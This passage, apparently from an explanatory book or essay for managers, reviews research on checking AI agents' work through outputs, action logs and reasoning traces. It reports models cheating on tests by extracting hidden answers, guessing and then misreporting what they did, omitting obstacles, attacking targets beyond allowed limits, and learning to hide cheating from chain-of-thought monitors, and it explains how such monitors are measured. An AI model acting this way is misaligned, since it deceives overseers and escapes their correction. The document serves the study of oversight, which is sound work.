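If all three causes would produce the same wrong total, P(symptom | cause) is the same for each, so each still has a one in three probability. "The total is too high" is true but gives the agent no reason to change the exchange rate rather than the price list. The agent might even subtract an arbitrary amount, making the total look right but leaving the fault in place for next month's report.

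To test their explanation, Wang and Wang added one instruction about the code, telling the agent to exclude the ground from collision checks. In each of three runs from scratch, the agent produced a successful scene within three cycles of feedback. This is good evidence that the agent could write the necessary code and that the ground was causing the problem. It is weaker evidence for process review, because the researchers gave the agent the answer and didn't test whether someone reading the code or a log would have found it. The earlier runs also stopped after two cycles, so the two sets of runs aren't fully comparable. The study used only one kind of task, one human evaluator and one family of models (Claude).

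The study also shows why more detailed instructions don't always fix this. In the sequence with the ground, the detailed instruction was part of the fault, since "every object" included something the agent should have ignored. A person who sees only pictures is unlikely to discover that her own instruction is wrong.

Wang and Wang accept that comments on the output may be enough when a visible failure points fairly directly to one cause. If a car is twice the size of the house, the comment "make the car smaller" will probably be enough. For longer chains of cause and effect, they suggest showing the reviewer more than the picture but less than the full code, such as a notice that the search for a position timed out.

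### Summaries that nobody can run

A reviewer can at least run a program or look at a 3D scene. A written summary of research is harder to test, because the reviewer has to read the papers behind it and can't tell from the text alone whether a study is missing.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) asked 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, to try CoSLR, an AI system for literature reviews. CoSLR helps plan the search, analyse the papers and write the report, and a person has to approve the work at set points before it continues. After about 15 minutes with the system, participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 were neutral and 19 chose 1 or 2.

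Islam and colleagues reasonably interpret the high ratings as a willingness to accept unchecked summaries, but the survey measured stated trust, not behaviour. Nobody in the study completed a full literature review or had a publication at stake. The finding is still relevant to output review because 15 minutes is too short to learn whether the summaries are trustworthy enough for a 4. Participants could judge the clarity of CoSLR's writing and its speed, but not whether it had left out an important paper.

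People who gave higher trust ratings also tended to expect the system to save them more time (ρ = 0.30, where ρ measures how closely two rankings agree). The researchers think both answers may partly reflect general enthusiasm for AI. The expected savings may also depend on skipping the checking, since that requires reading the papers, which is much of the work in a literature review.

### When the method changes the verdict

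Sometimes a result passes a direct test, but the reviewer still needs to know how the AI agent obtained it. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can run.

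METR detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

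If METR counted these attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon came to about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours, far beyond the range that its tasks can measure reliably. It also tried discarding the attempts, but that left no data for several of the long tasks and gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities. (Nor are they its latest work on the subject: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present METR's evidence from November.)

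The 11-hour and 270-hour figures differ only because of how METR treated the same attempts. A reviewer who saw only which submissions passed would have had no reason to question the higher figure. The lower figure still depends on METR having recognised the cheating, and METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

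This problem doesn't arise with the crates in the container because the AI agent can't alter their measurements or the program that checks the plan. An agent that can read or edit the test may pass it without doing the work. As precautions, reviewers can keep the test where the agent can't reach it and try the finished work on new cases. A program that only reproduces answers from a hidden file will probably fail on inputs the file doesn't cover.

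New cases won't help when the manager objects to the method itself. If an AI agent wins a 12% discount by falsely telling the supplier that the company plans to double its orders, the price on the contract is still genuine. The manager can find out about the false claim only from the agent's messages, or from the supplier when the larger orders don't arrive.

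## Reading the agent's reasoning and action record

The false promise to the supplier appears in the AI agent's messages but not in the contract. Other errors also leave evidence in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where agents' errors begin, found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs, no agent acted on that evidence.

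That is a good reason for a person to read the record, but only if people notice what the agents ignored. The most direct evidence of whether they do comes from Microsoft Research, where Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an AI agent that browses the web and displays a full trace of its work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

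### A guessed ticket price

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and two children, aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year.

Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

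Some invented prices show why the guess is hard to see. If the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

S = 4 × (2a + y) − P,

where a is the adult ticket, y the youth ticket and P the price of the passes. Suppose adults pay $35, the five-year-old pays $25 and the passes cost $350. Four visits cost $380, so the passes save $30. If the agent guesses $15 for the youth ticket, four visits seem to cost $340, and it reports that the passes would cost the family $10 more. A $10 error in one price becomes a $40 error in the result and reverses the advice.

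Suppose the mother reads a summary of the run. The agent opened the aquarium's website, collected the ticket prices, found the price of the passes, multiplied by four and compared the totals. She would have taken the same steps. But "collected the ticket prices" covers one price that the agent read and one that it made up. If she checks the multiplication, she'll find it correct. Participants in the third study often checked parts with a clear answer, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

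The agent also made choices that nobody had asked it to make. On the aquarium's site, it assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment. On the site of a museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The aquarium's site required visitors to tick a box to claim residency, so the agent seems to have taken whichever path needed less work.

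Ticket prices also varied by day. Of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. A more capable agent couldn't settle this by itself, because the right choice depends on when the family wants to go.

Participants who noticed a warning sign didn't always check further either. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another, in a pizza-ordering task, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart, although the cart contained two.

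### Showing reviewers less of the log

Participants found the full display long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter ones. A flowchart showed the main actions in order. A cited summary linked each claim to a screenshot. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were correct.

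| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The display that focused most on process was the worst at exposing errors. When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's method seemed sensible. "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable," one wrote. (These comments were about tasks other than the aquarium one.) A flowchart shows whether the agent chose a reasonable series of steps, but the error may be in how it carried out one of them.

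These percentages are only tentative evidence about the displays. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. The percentages for wrong answers are based on only 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Participants also spent longest on the list of requirements and went back to the full trace more often with it, so some of its advantage may come from extra reading.

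Reviewing the process can still be useful despite this result. The task required the agent to check whether the writer of a review had a child, and one participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never done so. Several participants found the list of requirements confusing because it separated the facts from the order in which the agent had found them.

The researchers therefore combined the list with the full trace for the third study. Reviewers could click on a requirement to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

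Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 3.8 minutes with the new interface and 4.5 minutes with the log (g = −0.65, though the confidence interval includes zero). Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). When participants missed an error, they were more confident in their judgement with the new interface than with the log (4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6; g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

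According to counts worked out from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the log and 13 of 24 with the new interface. Accuracy improved only because they rejected two right answers with the log and none with the new interface.

The ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. The comparison may understate how much the interface helps, since participants could search the web and many did the task again themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life.

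### Do traces create false trust?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested reasoning traces on people who couldn't easily work out the answers themselves. They gave high-school graduates, recruited online, problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant saw eight problems with an AI system's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

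The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one addition: the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments after the answer had already been generated.

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right. Their own results support this only in part. Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers that participants rejected equals twice the overall accuracy minus the share of right answers they accepted:

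| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 47% |
| Full trace | 76% | 45% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% |

(Another table in the paper gives slightly different figures, with 46% of wrong answers rejected both with the answer alone and with the full trace.)

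The last column shows false trust as the researchers define it, which was highest when participants saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. They may be right, but the result doesn't support their claim that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone. Traces made participants much more willing to accept right answers and hardly changed how they treated wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument noticeably increased acceptance of wrong answers.

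Signal detection theory separates the two effects. With the full trace, sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to about 0.6, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The criterion (c) also rose, from about 0.2 to about 0.4. Here H is again the share of wrong answers that people rejected and F is the share of right answers that they rejected, so a higher c means a stronger leaning towards accepting. The two changes roughly cancelled out for wrong answers, and people rejected about the same share of them as they did without the full trace. Showing people arguments for and against an answer raised sensitivity by almost as much and left the criterion unchanged.

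That makes the two-sided display the most promising of the five for finding errors, but there is little evidence for it. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the improvement from 47% to 53% amounts to six or seven judgements. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, the margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points.

Participants were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI system had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the actual trace. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found a trace helpful and 36% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67%, compared with 56%). A reviewer who can't follow the reasoning may be right to treat that as a reason to doubt the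 answer.

### Mistakes on the page and missing steps

Reading a trace exposes some kinds of error much more reliably than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture, a short description of a moral situation, and an AI system's judgement with its reasoning. In some versions, the researchers had altered sound reasoning by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inserting an invented detail. They asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

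| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A missing step in an AI agent's reasoning is harder to spot than a contradiction, which a careful reader can find in the text, because the reader has to think of what should have been there. For example, if the agent discusses four suppliers' prices and then recommends one of five suppliers, every sentence may be correct even though the fifth supplier's price is missing.

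People who missed an error trusted the system about as much (3.12) as people who had read sound reasoning (3.23). The researchers also checked unaltered reasoning from six AI models. Missing steps, the fault people find hardest to see, were also the most common, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the examples. Participants may have considered some of these steps too obvious to mention, and moral judgements about pictures differ from supplier reports. Even so, people will apparently meet this fault more often than any other.

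Participants also reported errors less often when the wording was confident (40.5% of items with phrases such as "without doubt") than when it was neutral (47.0%) or hedged (50.4%). These averages are too low to be for the flawed reasoning alone, so they probably include the sound examples too. Confident wording may therefore have made people less inclined to report errors, whether or not the reasoning was flawed. It had no detectable effect on how much they said they trusted the system.

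The layout of the reasoning may also matter. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 participants recruited in university classes. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. The researchers chose problems that the model had solved correctly in all six formats, then planted one wrong calculation or false premise in some of the traces.

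With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of the correct traces. With a format that set out a plan and then carried it out, they found the faulty step 57.1% of the time and raised false alarms on 19.2%. With a third format, which split the problem into smaller questions, they found the faulty step 90.5% of the time but raised the most false alarms (20.8%). Yet more people chose the plan-first format as their favourite (26%) than the step-by-step format (22%).

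The false-alarm rates are based on very few judgements. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, and some of those traces were flawed, so 7.7% and 19.2% could represent two and five false alarms out of 26. The factual questions had planted errors in only two of the formats, which makes the comparison less even. The traces were also short, averaging about four steps, so the results may not apply to a log of 400 actions in plain order.

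Still, the 95.5% is a useful contrast with the 39.4% for missing steps. Lim's team planted only errors that a reader could point to, in traces short enough to read in full, and reading the reasoning works well under those conditions.

A mistake in the reasoning doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, though. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), an analysis of how steps in models' reasoning depend on one another, found that most of the erroneous steps weren't used to derive the final answer. A model may try a bad idea and abandon it. A manager who finds a mistake in the trace should therefore check whether the recommendation depends on it before rejecting the report, so that she doesn't throw away good work.

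### When an explanation is worth checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) explain some of these mixed results by suggesting that people choose whether an explanation is worth the effort of using it. When the researchers made a task harder to do alone or from the AI system's answer alone, people used the explanations and relied less on wrong answers. When they made the explanations harder to understand, people used them less and overreliance rose. Overreliance fell again when people could earn a larger bonus for doing the task properly.

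We can write this as two conditions. Let V<sub>e</sub> be the cost of checking the work through the explanation, V<sub>a</sub> the cost of checking the answer directly, and G what the reviewer expects to gain from a check. She has a reason to use the explanation when

V<sub>e</sub> < V<sub>a</sub> and V<sub>e</sub> < G.

Suppose it takes the mother six minutes to look up the aquarium's prices and ten to read the agent's log. She'd be better off ignoring the log and looking up the prices, as many of the participants at Microsoft did. But if the agent says in one line that it estimated the youth price, and links to the ticket page, she can check that price in a minute. Whether she does depends on how much the answer matters to her.

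The results from the exam problems fit this account. People who said they knew the answer immediately made correct judgements 80% of the time when they saw only the AI system's answer, and 64% of the time when they also saw the trace. For those who said they couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 47% and 59%. A trace seems to be most useful to a reviewer with no quicker way to check. (Participants rated their own knowledge, and the groups who knew the answers were probably small.)

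Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the answer is correct. An account of how the system reasoned doesn't necessarily do that. If an AI agent writes that a supplier is "reliable, responsive and competitively priced", a manager can read the description quickly, but it doesn't help her check the agent's judgment because the agent would write much the same about a bad supplier.

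The exam study suggests how little such a check may help. Suppose an AI agent is right 90% of the time, so the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1. If its reviewer accepts 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, as participants with the full trace did, her approval multiplies those odds by 76/55, or about 1.4. After she reads a long trace and approves the answer, the probability that it is right has risen only from 90% to about 92.5%.

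Fok and Weld add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever kind of explanation the system provides. A manager can check a price or a delivery date against a source, but no trace will let her quickly verify that one firm will be the best development partner over the next ten years.

### What to put in the record

A useful record is therefore one that makes particular claims quick to check and draws attention to the ones most likely to be wrong. For the aquarium task, it could be a short table. The prices are again invented:

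| Item | Value used | Basis | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult ticket | $35 | Ticket page, weekday price | Is the family going on weekdays? |
| Youth ticket | $15 | Looked for and not found; estimated | Find the real price |
| Two-year-old | Free | Ticket page | Follow the link |
| Residency | Outside Washington | Assumed | Does the family live in the state? |
| Annual passes | $350 | Membership page | Follow the link |

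The mother can see within seconds that the second and fourth rows need her attention. A flowchart of the same run might have a single box for "find prices".

The agent's list of assumptions should include choices it made without asking. For a supplier comparison, these might include the order size, the currency and the decision to leave out delivery charges. Participants in Microsoft's second study praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One liked that it showed the other options the agent had.

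The record needs to describe sources in enough detail for the reviewer to find and judge them. Participants worried when the agent had taken a fact from an AI-generated search summary or the title of a search result instead of the page itself. A link to a supplier's current price list, with the date and the filters the agent applied, is much quicker to check than a link to the supplier's home page.

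The most useful addition to the record may be a list of what the agent looked for and didn't find, such as "no price list found for the fifth supplier". Readers are much better at noticing a problem stated in the text than a missing step. The benefit of such a list is an inference from the experiments on flawed reasoning, which didn't test one on people. The record should also distinguish between a requirement that the evidence contradicts and one for which the agent found no evidence. Microsoft's final interface marked the first with a red cross and the second with a yellow question mark.

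Asking another AI system to look for omissions can produce many false alarms. When Park, Deng and colleagues gave a model a general instruction to find errors, it caught 31% of the missing steps. An instruction aimed at omissions raised that to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the correct examples. A reviewer who received that many false alarms would soon have reason to ignore the warnings.

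The record could also include the best case against the agent's recommendation, since arguments on both sides at least didn't make participants in the exam study more accepting. The manager would read that the supplier is the cheapest but has missed two delivery dates this year, and she could then check those dates.

For logs that a person must read closely, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) offers a sensible procedure. Its reviewers studied failed runs by web-browsing agents, with each action listed beside screenshots from before and after it. They looked for the first error that seriously reduced the agent's chance of finishing the task, and they didn't count harmless exploration as a mistake. However, they already knew that the runs had failed, while a manager with a finished report doesn't know whether the agent succeeded.

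The record's reliability also depends on who fills it in. The researchers at Microsoft prepared theirs by hand, but a company would need software to do it. If the agent fills in its own record, it may list a guessed price as one it found, leaving the reviewer with a false entry. It is safer to have software fill in the facts it can take from the action log, such as which pages the agent opened and whether the price it used appears on any of them. If $15 isn't on the ticket page, the software can mark that row for checking, whatever the agent wrote.

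## Whether the stated reasoning matches what the agent did

The model writes most of the record but not the action log, so software can use the log to catch a guessed price. In the comparison of five suppliers, the log shows only four price lists. Suppose the model's reasoning includes the line "the fifth supplier's prices are probably similar", and the summary at the top of the memo reads "compared prices from all five suppliers". The manager should rely most on the log, less on the reasoning and least on the summary.

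| Record | What writes it | What it is good evidence of | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | The software around the model | The pages the agent opened and the commands it sent | Why the agent acted, and sometimes whether the action worked |
| Stated reasoning | The model, as it works | Considerations that the model put into words | Influences that it never put into words |
| Summary | A model, usually afterwards | What the agent claims to have done | Failed attempts, guesses and skipped steps |

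A display labelled as a log may also contain the model's own words. In Microsoft's pizza-ordering task, one line listed three items when the cart held two. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't say whether the software or the model wrote it. The line was only a claim if the model wrote it, but if the software did, it may have correctly recorded three clicks, one of which failed. Either way, checking the cart would have shown how many items it held. When an action matters, a supervisor should check its result, such as the order confirmation, as well as the log.

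Most commercial products show users a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the full text. ChatGPT does this, and OpenAI has argued that displaying the full text would make it part of the product and hard to keep out of the model's training. Summaries also save reading. *HANSEL* notes that the record of a shopping task can include many repeated searches that contribute nothing to the answer. But users can verify a summary only by checking it against what the agent did.

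A summary may also leave out what the reader most needs to know. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi relays OpenAI's November 2026 finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A price list that wouldn't load is one such obstacle.

Questioning the agent afterwards only partly solves the problem. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint in a meaningful way. A second model then tried to work out what had happened, and learned less from the replies alone than from the reasoning the models generated before replying. A manager who asks "did you open all five price lists?" sees only the reply.

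### Testing the reasoning with hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's stated reasoning, or "chain of thought", matches the reasoning it actually uses. The model's internal computation is hard to interpret, so researchers usually look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model might answer yes to both "Is supplier A cheaper than B?" and "Is supplier B cheaper than A?" and give a plausible argument each time. It may have been biased towards yes before it wrote either argument.

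Researchers can also edit the reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study of Claude models cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes half of its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

The best-known test uses a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. The basic score is

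faithfulness = switches where the reasoning mentions using the hint / all switches to the hinted answer.

Suppose researchers have an agent run 100 supplier comparisons twice, adding a note the second time that the finance director likes supplier C. The agent switches to C in 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the note in 10 of those, so the score is 25%. Some of the switches may be due to chance, because models don't always give the same answer twice. If chance explains 4 of the 30 switches where the reasoning doesn't mention the note, the score rises to 10 out of 36, or 28%.

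Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. They also trained a model in six settings, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

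Those figures are out of date, because newer models have replaced both models in the hint test. They also came from hints that a model could follow without working anything out. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR replied in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was too complicated to use without written working, the reasoning nearly always showed the model using it. A model can follow a note that says "choose C" without any working, but it probably needs written working to convert 30 prices at last year's exchange rate, so a reader has a better chance of spotting the outdated rate in the reasoning.

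### How much a monitor can learn

A supervisor can notice that something has gone wrong without a complete account of the model's computation. OpenAI's 2025 study therefore measures "monitorability", which is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding test. Faithfulness doesn't guarantee monitorability. *Lie to Me* describes earlier research in which models appeared faithful but were hard to monitor because they omitted key factors.

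Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measure whether a person can follow a model's written reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). They had an AI model score the reasoning of several leading models on difficult problems, and the scores were high. A manager can check coverage by asking whether she could get from the written steps to the recommendation, but good coverage doesn't prove that the model used those steps.

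OpenAI's own suite has 13 evaluations. Some add a hint and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. Others ask which steps the agent took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether the agent cheated. The score, called g-mean², multiplies the monitor's detection rate by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = H × (1 − F),

where H is the share of real cases that the monitor finds and F is the share of innocent ones that it flags. A monitor that flags everything scores zero. The two reviewers who were each 92% accurate, one catching 4 of 10 errors and the other all 10, would score 0.39 and 0.91.

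In December 2025, OpenAI concluded that most leading models were fairly monitorable. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, didn't appear to reduce monitorability much, though OpenAI had examined only two training runs.

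OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. Sometimes the reasoning is empty or nearly so. When Astra writes its reasoning at length, most of the gap with Sol closes.

Some differences between Astra and Sol remain when the reasoning is longer. In a test on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them on independent grounds. However, Astra's final answers in that test cited the opinion more often than Sol's did. On coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as normal code cleanup, while Sol wrote more explicitly about bypassing the constraint. A reviewer who searches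 for suspicious words would find fewer in Astra's reasoning than in Sol's.

OpenAI's monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only actions and outputs, though OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to quirks in the tests. Letting the monitors read the reasoning too still helped considerably on average.

Reasoning that raises the right concern doesn't show that the agent acted on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation. In a group of runs especially likely to tempt it beyond the task's limits, Astra considered those limits in its reasoning every time but still often attacked targets outside them. A supervisor who finds "I should stay within the approved budget" in the reasoning should therefore check what the agent spent.

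Astra may write out less of its reasoning partly because it has less need to. When OpenAI switched off written reasoning, Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models. OpenAI has no current plans to offer this mode. Inc. Russia reports that a later OpenAI study also linked the decline in transparency since GPT-5 to model architecture, training methods and efforts to cut computing costs.

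The change in architecture has worried people outside OpenAI too. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that the change lets a model compute for longer before writing each piece of text, so more of its work may be hidden. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

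Developers could recover some transparency by using a smaller model that reasons at length. OpenAI found in 2025 that such a model is easier to monitor and can perform nearly as well as a larger one that reasons briefly, but it uses more computing power. Developers also test whether models can deliberately hide information from a monitor, which is a separate problem from these everyday omissions.

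### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

Developers training a model can reward it for correct steps or for a correct answer. This is the closest machine counterpart to a manager's choice between judging employees on process and judging them on results. One difference is that an employee may work differently because she expects to be judged, whereas training changes the model itself.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school-level problems. Both kinds led to similar rates of wrong final answers. But to get correct steps too, the researchers needed feedback on steps, or feedback from a trained scoring model that imitated it. Their best results reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from a previous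 best of 14.0%.

A manager who sees only totals can miss mistakes in the work behind them, just as someone who gives feedback only on answers can. If an AI agent leaves out a $200 delivery charge and also misses a $200 discount, the total is right, but the two mistakes may not cancel next month.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested two scoring models on harder competition problems. They trained one on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and the other on whether final answers were correct. From many attempts at each problem, each model chose the attempt it scored highest. The model trained on steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the one trained on answers. That comparison is uneven because the models had different training data, but feedback on steps also did better in a smaller experiment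 that controlled for this.

Unlike answer labels, step labels show where a solution goes wrong. Answer labels also count a solution as good when it reaches the right answer by luck. But both studies used mathematics, where a person can usually tell whether a step is valid. Reviewing steps in that setting fits Eisenhardt's theory that managers should control behaviour when they can specify the right steps. Neither study tested whether the model internally used the steps it wrote, and a model can learn to write valid steps that don't reflect how it reached its answer.

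### When good-looking reasoning earns a reward

In mathematics, rewording a false step doesn't make it true. Feedback becomes riskier when the scorer can judge only how the reasoning looks. Suppose a model in training earns 1 point if its code passes a test and loses 1 point if its reasoning reveals that it cheated. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward |
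|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes that it is cheating | 0 |
| Cheats and writes nothing about it | 1 |

With the penalty, open cheating gets less reward than honest work, but hidden cheating still gets the most. Training tends to strengthen whatever gets the most reward, so the model may learn to leave the cheating out of its reasoning.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI report that a model being trained on coding tasks found ways to pass the tests without solving the problems. For two common tricks, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of cases, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The researchers then penalised the model whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This prevented some cheating at first, but with enough training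 the model kept cheating without revealing the intention in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of it.

OpenAI now says it aims to keep automated graders, the AI models that score other models during training, from seeing the reasoning. Graders have still seen it by accident in some recent training, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of those cases. OpenAI argued that the accidents hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed.

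OpenAI is "fairly confident" that training put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's reasoning. Avoiding direct grading may therefore not be enough to keep reasoning informative. OpenAI's 2025 study warned that length limits give a model an incentive to write less, even when no grader reads the text. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, which should help it notice such changes earlier.

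A manager can make a similar mistake in her instructions. If she tells the agent always to confirm that it checked every source, it will probably write that it did. She would learn more by asking for the date on each price list, because she can check those dates against the lists.

### What a manager can infer

Many safety researchers treat stated reasoning as useful but incomplete evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls it a unique opportunity for safety but "not a panacea". The strongest support for this view is that monitors usually detect more when they can read the reasoning.

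On this view, a manager should take a warning in the reasoning seriously and read much less into its absence. Suppose an AI agent guesses a price in 10% of its reports. When it guesses, its reasoning mentions the guess 60% of the time. When it doesn't guess, the reasoning wrongly suggests a guess 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(guess | mentioned) = 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 87%

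P(guess | not mentioned) = 0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.99) = 4%.

If a new version of the model writes less and mentions only 25% of its guesses, a mention still means a 74% chance that it guessed. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a guess, the chance is nearly 8%, only slightly below the 10% she started with. A decline in monitorability therefore mainly reduces how confident she can be in reports with no warnings. She would be wrong to treat a drop in warnings after an update as a sign of better work.

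Kambhampati and colleagues argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) that the reasoning text a model writes doesn't describe its computation at all. Some of their evidence comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), in which Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Models trained on steps from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and sometimes better, so writing the steps evidently helped even when they had nothing to do with the problem.

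That is good evidence that intermediate text can be useful without being meaningful. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI agents, because the researchers trained these models from scratch on a narrow task. The view can also account for monitors that predict behaviour from reasoning, since a text can be associated with what a model does without describing how the model does it.

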